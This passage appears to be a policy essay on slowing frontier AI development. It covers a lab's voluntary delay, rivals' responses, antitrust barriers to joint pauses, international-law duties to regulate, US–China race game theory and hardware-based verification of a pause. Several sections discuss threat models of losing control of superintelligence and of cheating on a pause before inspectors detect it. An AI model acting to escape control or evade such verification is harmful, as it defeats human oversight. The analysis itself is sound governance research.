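Altman and Brockman published their reply within hours. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They also wanted companies to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new capability threshold. They argued that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. But they did not match Anthropic's delay with a new one of their own. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that they did not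 mention laws or government action, and Webtekno notes that they proposed no means of enforcement.

They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests as a common yardstick. OpenAI published figures for its own models even though competitors might learn from them. Two companies in a stag hunt need a shared measure so that each can see whether the other is holding back. Perplexity is not ready for that purpose. Pachocki concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains that models make by reasoning at length. OpenAI also calculated its figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them.

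Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement." Outsiders cannot tell from these releases whether Google slowed its training, since the models may have finished training months earlier. Rivals cannot respond to restraint they don't know about, so Google should have disclosed any restraint or, if there was none, stated the terms on which it would hold back.

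Nobody had fully matched Anthropic's delay by early December, so it remained unilateral. It still has value because a six-week delay tests whether a company can slow down without losing its position in the race, and the result may change what rivals expect. Anthropic is better placed to run such a test than a company that is far behind.

### Motive, cartel, or too little

People suspected Anthropic of using safety to gain a commercial advantage before these essays appeared. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House official responsible for AI, accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders were sincere. The same article quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that the staff are sincere but thinks that by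 building AI anyway they make building it look acceptable for everybody.

The timing in 2026 strengthened the suspicion. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and published the second essay 11 days later. *Same Song, New Ticker* found that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, which described it as a risk to investors. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the news spread, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

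A false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties, which makes it more likely that the delay was real and not invented to impress investors after the listing. A company can also do what it owes for selfish reasons, just as a shop can give correct change to protect its reputation. Motive matters more for predicting what the company will do next. If Anthropic slows down only while investors approve, it will speed up again when a rival pulls ahead, which is a good reason to want a law.

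Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the law itself. He argues that rules written around companies with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out newcomers, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so a small firm would not have to pay for audits. But it would face the rules once it caught up, and a coordinated slowdown could keep the leading companies in their current order. Legislators could reduce this problem by making the company that is ahead wait the longest.

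Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that the proposal would give dangerous work official approval, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. This criticism is stronger than the complaint about motives, because if nobody can judge a model's safety, even honest examiners cannot make models safe by examining them one by one. The best reply is that the developer should bear the burden of proof, but a strict regulator might then block most frontier training, which Amodei does not want.

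### The antitrust obstacle

Even if every company wanted to wait, they could not simply agree to do so. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A pact between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to release nothing for six months would look very much like an agreement to limit output.

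Safety is a poor defence to an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that only Congress could decide that competition itself was too harmful. There is good reason to be this strict, because companies that agree to slow a technology may slow the parts of it that protect people. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of jointly holding back devices to reduce pollution.

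The law also creates a problem for conditional offers. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, of inviting its only major rival to collude. Valassis's chief executive had said on a call with investors that the company would stop competing for the rival's customers if the rival did the same. A company that announces "we will delay our model if Google delays its own" is making a similar kind of offer, though for a very different purpose.

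Each company may still lawfully delay its own models, publish its test results and give evaluators access. Agreements on common safety tests are easier to defend than agreements on release dates, because courts normally weigh the benefits of such standards. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict them all, under a principle the Supreme Court recognised in 1961. Congress could exempt supervised safety agreements from the Sherman Act, or make them unnecessary by setting the limits itself.

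A company that blames antitrust law for its failure to slow down should therefore ask Congress for one of these changes. Anthropic's record on this is disputed. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of the second essay, but writes that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. In the essay, by contrast, as quoted by thezvi, Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Bullock proposes that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. OpenAI and Google could also say whether they support it, and none of the three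 would have to delay a model.

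## What states owe their citizens and one another

Unlike a company, a government can order every developer on its territory to slow down, exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, and negotiate with the governments of foreign rivals. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI, because it might cause human extinction.

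### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Their argument has five steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment.
2. AI threatens serious or irreversible damage, the kind of threat that the principle covers.
3. The principle requires states to act against such threats and does not merely allow them to.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including uncertain ones and those that private companies create.
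5. States must therefore assess and regulate the existential risk from AI.

Lawyers disagree about whether precaution is a general principle of international law. Treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and biodiversity include it, and world trade rules let governments restrict food provisionally while the science is incomplete. But a World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the court used precaution to interpret other rules. None of these cases was about a technology like AI.

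It is easier to accept that AI meets the threshold. When small island states asked for action on the climate in 1991, they warned against waiting for conclusive evidence, saying, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Conclusive evidence of loss of control over AI could also come too late to prevent the harm.

It is less clear whether precaution creates an obligation. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2011 opinion about deep-sea mining, in which an international tribunal said that states must take precautions over the companies they sponsor once there are "plausible indications of potential risks." A sponsoring state's position resembles that of a government with an AI company on its territory. However, the mining regulations already required precaution, and no such regulations exist for AI. On a weaker reading, precaution permits states to act but does not require them to. Even then, a country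 that kept out a dangerous foreign model could defend itself against a trade complaint by citing a 2001 asbestos case, in which the WTO's appeal body ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion among scientists.

Human rights treaties bind states but not companies, so applying them to AI companies depends on a state's duty to protect people from harm by others. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in 2019 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. Rulings in individual cases have not gone as far. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey over a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people, but an expert report had warned the authorities beforehand. In 2022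 the committee considered harm from sea-level rise that was 10 to 15 years away, and did not find that Australia had violated the Torres Strait Islanders' right to life. Judges have yet to apply the duty to a danger whose existence experts dispute.

The treaty is also weakest for the two states that matter most. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States has ratified it but has long maintained that it owes nothing under the treaty to people outside its territory. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds every state. Custom does prohibit arbitrary killing, but it is much less certain that it requires precautions against uncertain dangers.

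The legal argument may be stronger in Europe. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and it rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. A Dutch court might one day have to consider whether the government may license exports of ASML's chip-making machines without assessing what the chips will be used to build.

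Even if every step of the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate. European case law requires states to license, secure and supervise dangerous activities, but lets them choose the means. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that a government responsible for protecting its citizens would have to stop superintelligence now. One can defend that view on moral grounds, but the cases do not establish a legal duty to do so.

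Druzin and colleagues do not think cost-benefit analysis should decide whether a state acts. The Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, which they take to mean reaching a given level of safety at the lowest cost. They also point out that Sunstein, whom opponents of AI regulation often cite, supports a large safety margin against catastrophes of unknown probability. This is a good answer to critics who would postpone regulation until AI's benefits and risks can be compared exactly. But a government cannot use cost-effectiveness to decide how much safety to aim for, which is what supporters of a six-month delay and supporters of a permanent ban disagree about.

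The professors also argue that no legitimate aim could justify human extinction, but nobody proposes that one could. The dispute is about how much *risk* of extinction an aim can justify.

### The security argument

The duty to protect life also covers threats from abroad, so a government can use it to argue against stopping frontier AI development. If the United States stopped and China built superintelligence, the Chinese government might gain a military advantage that nobody could overcome, and its rulers might never lose power. A government that let this happen out of caution would have failed its most basic duty, and no later government could correct the mistake.

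A lead in the AI race might also make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead to spend more time on alignment (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). President Trump expressed a simpler version of this view in September 2026, when he said that winning would help to address the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

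*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how a government might reason. In the example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. The US government considers Chinese domination no better than extinction, so it accepts the 10% risk to avoid the 20% risk and builds superintelligence.

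Extinction and domination should be weighed separately. If China is also 10% likely to lose control of its system, American restraint leads to a 2% risk of extinction and an 18% risk of Chinese domination. Building carries a 10% risk of extinction, so it is better only if domination is at least 44% as bad as extinction. Many people would say that it is. But a few people could also use a successful American system to seize power at home. If the chance of that were 10%, and their rule were as bad as China's, domination would have to be about 89% as bad as extinction to justify building.

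These percentages are invented, so the comparison has to rest on what people know about each danger. Loss of control requires only that somebody, in any country, build a system they cannot control. For China to dominate, its government must want superintelligence, get it first, keep control of it, and gain an advantage large enough to defeat countries with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt the first of these conditions, because China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were racing to superintelligence. However, governments often hide their military plans, and American talk of a race could persuade China to join one. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces.

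Unlike extinction, domination might not be permanent. It is also easier to guard against, because a government can restrict chip exports, protect its models from theft and keep its nuclear forces secure without building superintelligence first. The main protection against loss of control is to avoid building the system until people know how to control it.

A long pause by one country is therefore much harder to defend than a slowdown that preserves its lead, as Steel's consistency test also implies. The security argument has little force against a pause that both countries can verify, unless one of them could break out of it before the other had time to respond.

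### Whether a race defeats itself

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion.

If both assumptions are true, the race could start a war. China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the danger, did not know about the project, or thought it could win. Under the assumptions, China does understand the danger, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. If China thinks it can win, the race is close and the United States has no lead that would give it time to work on safety. Chinese spying would not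 solve the problem either, because China would keep up if the spying worked and have more reason to attack if it failed.

The assumptions also make loss of control more likely. A slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast. That speed would also leave researchers the least time to develop ways of controlling it. If researchers did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which could end the democracy the race was meant to save.

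Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, the same game as the stag hunt between companies. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 11%. They therefore think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

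The threshold is low because they think a state gains little by winning alone and loses little by trusting a state that cheats. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Value of racing alone | Value of holding back alone | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 11 | 0 | No confidence is enough |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation modelled the race in 2025. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. A government that fears domination above all belongs in the third row. It could still prefer a joint pause but would want good inspections.

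Rendall and colleagues oppose racing too, but they doubt it would lead to a preventive war. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Cyberattacks might not stop the research. They think a state could become willing to attack if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, just as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

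This reply also points to a limit of *The Manhattan Trap*, which addresses only people who accept its assumptions. Trump does not seem to be one of them. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said in September, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* in The Straits Times. But he also says that whoever wins AI wins, and the case for his policy depends on what he means by this. If the winner gets a richer economy and better weapons for some years, coming second would be bad but reversible, and avoiding it could not justify a risk of extinction. If the winner gets permanent military supremacy, he has to face the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe.

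In 2026 the companies that sell chatbots also use AI to build its successors, often in the same data centres. A treaty against superintelligence would therefore have to restrict a profitable industry, and inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work inside it. This undermines one reason for optimism about such a treaty, which was that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, as the restricted technology usually is where arms control has succeeded.

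### How a pause could be verified

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a hardware solution to this problem, a "hardwired pause" in which manufacturers would make only chips that run approved models. These inference-only chips would lack some of the operations needed to train a new model efficiently. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the report, write in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus, that this would stop both people and AI systems from training successor models.

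A few governments could enforce the change because so few companies can make the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC needs ASML's machines, each of which takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, according to an article in Mint. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a handful of places. China has tried hard to build its own supply chain but still depends on foreign parts.

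Existing chips are a bigger problem. Until inference-only chips replaced them, inspectors would have to register nearly all of them and check that they were not being used for training. Fithian thinks that most would be easy to find, because they are so expensive that their owners report them to the tax authorities. A small secret project might escape notice but could not advance the frontier. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for about four to six months. A cheat would have to take that many chips out of profitable use and convince everyone for months that they were still serving customers. Fithian adds that China as a whole has less of this hardware than OpenAI does.

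How long this would work depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If a run needs 100,000 chips today and efficiency doubles every year, the same run will need about 3,100 chips in five years and about 100 in ten.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Chips needed after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| 2-fold | 3,100 | 98 |
| 3-fold | 410 | 2 |

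Epoch AI estimated that efficiency improved about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, hiding a run as large as Astra's would be easy long before a ten-year pause was over. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers test new methods by training models. But the estimate of a decade or more is plausible only if the agreement slows this research as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes such a regime, which would prohibit training runs above a set size, gather large groups of chips in monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or lets people train a model across scattered machines. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few mathematicians working on a new idea than to count chips.

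An agreement must also leave each side enough time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If both keep building data centres during the pause, a side that cheats could advance faster each year. Suppose cheating would at first take 12 months to produce a decisive lead, and inspectors need six months to detect it. If computing power doubles twice and progress speeds up in proportion, cheating will take only three months to produce that lead, too little time for inspectors to detect it. Using inference-only chips in the new data centres would help, because the centres would then be of little use for training.

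They would also make it safer to end the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left unused during an agreement could cause a very fast jump afterwards. Timing also matters. In the paper's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the developer waits, but removes 0.201 later. A pause that begins after about 13 months increases the danger, because by then the model the developer keeps using is riskier.

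### Objections to a joint pause

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that treaties do not stop dangerous technologies. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, five recognised states had nuclear weapons, and four more have acquired them since. The paper also argues that American protection did far more than the treaty to stop allies from building their own. This is a fair warning against relying on signed treaties alone. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade, so four more in half a century is hardly a complete failure. With AI, however, even one successful violation could be enough to cause irreversible harm.

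Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate only after an AI disaster has killed people, and says that nobody could yet verify China's compliance with confidence. Presidents can make some agreements without the Senate, though a successor can easily abandon them. His point about verification is more serious, and Fithian concedes that the tools are not ready. If Harris is right that a deal will come only after a disaster, governments need to develop those tools beforehand, because they will have no time to do so afterwards.

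*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, objects that nobody can uninvent knowledge once it has spread, and argues that governments should instead control the most dangerous uses of AI. A pause on new training would indeed not affect models that people have already downloaded, and existing models could still do more if people gave them better tools or let them work for longer. These are reasons to control uses as well, but they do not show that new training is safe.

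The proposal for a hardwired pause lists problems with its own plan. Governments might lose patience, or miss too many chips in the first count. The companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolies unless regulators controlled their prices. To keep some research going, the proposal suggests internationally governed sites where scientists could train models openly.

### Where governments stand

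Trump has refused to slow down. He accepts the need for some regulation but has not said what it should be, and he argues the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, as NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports. His former AI adviser David Sacks says that companies worried about their own models can slow down without anyone's permission. Trump also signed the companies' voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt its controls.

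His administration has nevertheless intervened when it saw a direct threat. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the administration set up voluntary reviews of models before release, then used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, which forced the company to switch them off for everyone. The American government can evidently stop a frontier model quickly, and the dispute is about which dangers justify doing so.

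Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed to outlaw building additional AI computing power in the United States. This would be fairly easy to enforce, but it would also limit the use of existing models, including in medicine. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a separate bill to ban superintelligence. That ban would target the danger more directly, but regulators would need a test they could apply before anyone has built a superintelligence. Amodei rejects a full pause and wants democracies to agree on standards and then negotiate with China.

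China did not welcome his call for a slowdown. Its foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could disrupt efforts to govern AI. In June, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a paper by scholars at Fudan University, had noted that Anthropic called for a possible pause days after it reportedly filed to sell shares. At a summit in New Delhi, President Xi Jinping instead promoted open-source AI and a global governance pact, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*. Open models let poorer countries share in the benefits, but if a dangerous one were released, no treaty could recall it.

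The United States and China have reached a few limited agreements on AI. In 2024 they declared that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. During the visit, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump had written before the visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Neither government has offered to slow its AI development if the other does.

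On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Without the two leading countries, such a framework could improve testing elsewhere but could not slow the race.

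### What a state owes before any agreement

States, like companies, still have duties when there is no agreement. The first is to negotiate. In 2001 the tribunal that later gave the opinion on mining held that "prudence and caution" required Britain and Ireland to share information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant. They did not have to agree about how dangerous the plant was. The United States and China could likewise report AI incidents to each other and work together on safety research, which Rendall and colleagues think might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail. Each should also state the terms on which it would accept a pause, because a government that has never made an offer does not know whether its rival would refuse.

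A state also owes its citizens the means to verify an agreement. It should count the chips on its territory, fund research on inspection tools and protect employees who report secret training. The Institute for Progress recommends that national AI institutes develop verification methods together. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, defend such preparations even though they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. Two of their criteria are that a measure should have few downsides if the danger proves small and should not put more cautious countries at a disadvantage. A register of chips would meet both. It would become harder to compile each year, as companies install more chips and need fewer of them for a dangerous training run.

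The remaining duty is to regulate at home, which does not require a rival's consent. A government can license the largest training runs, inspect the companies and make them report accidents. It can also require them to protect their models from theft, which makes AI safer and preserves the country's lead. Stricter limits reduce that lead, so a government may reasonably make the longest delays depend on what its rivals do. If they refuse every offer, it may try to stay ahead of them, but it cannot justify letting its companies go faster than staying ahead requires.
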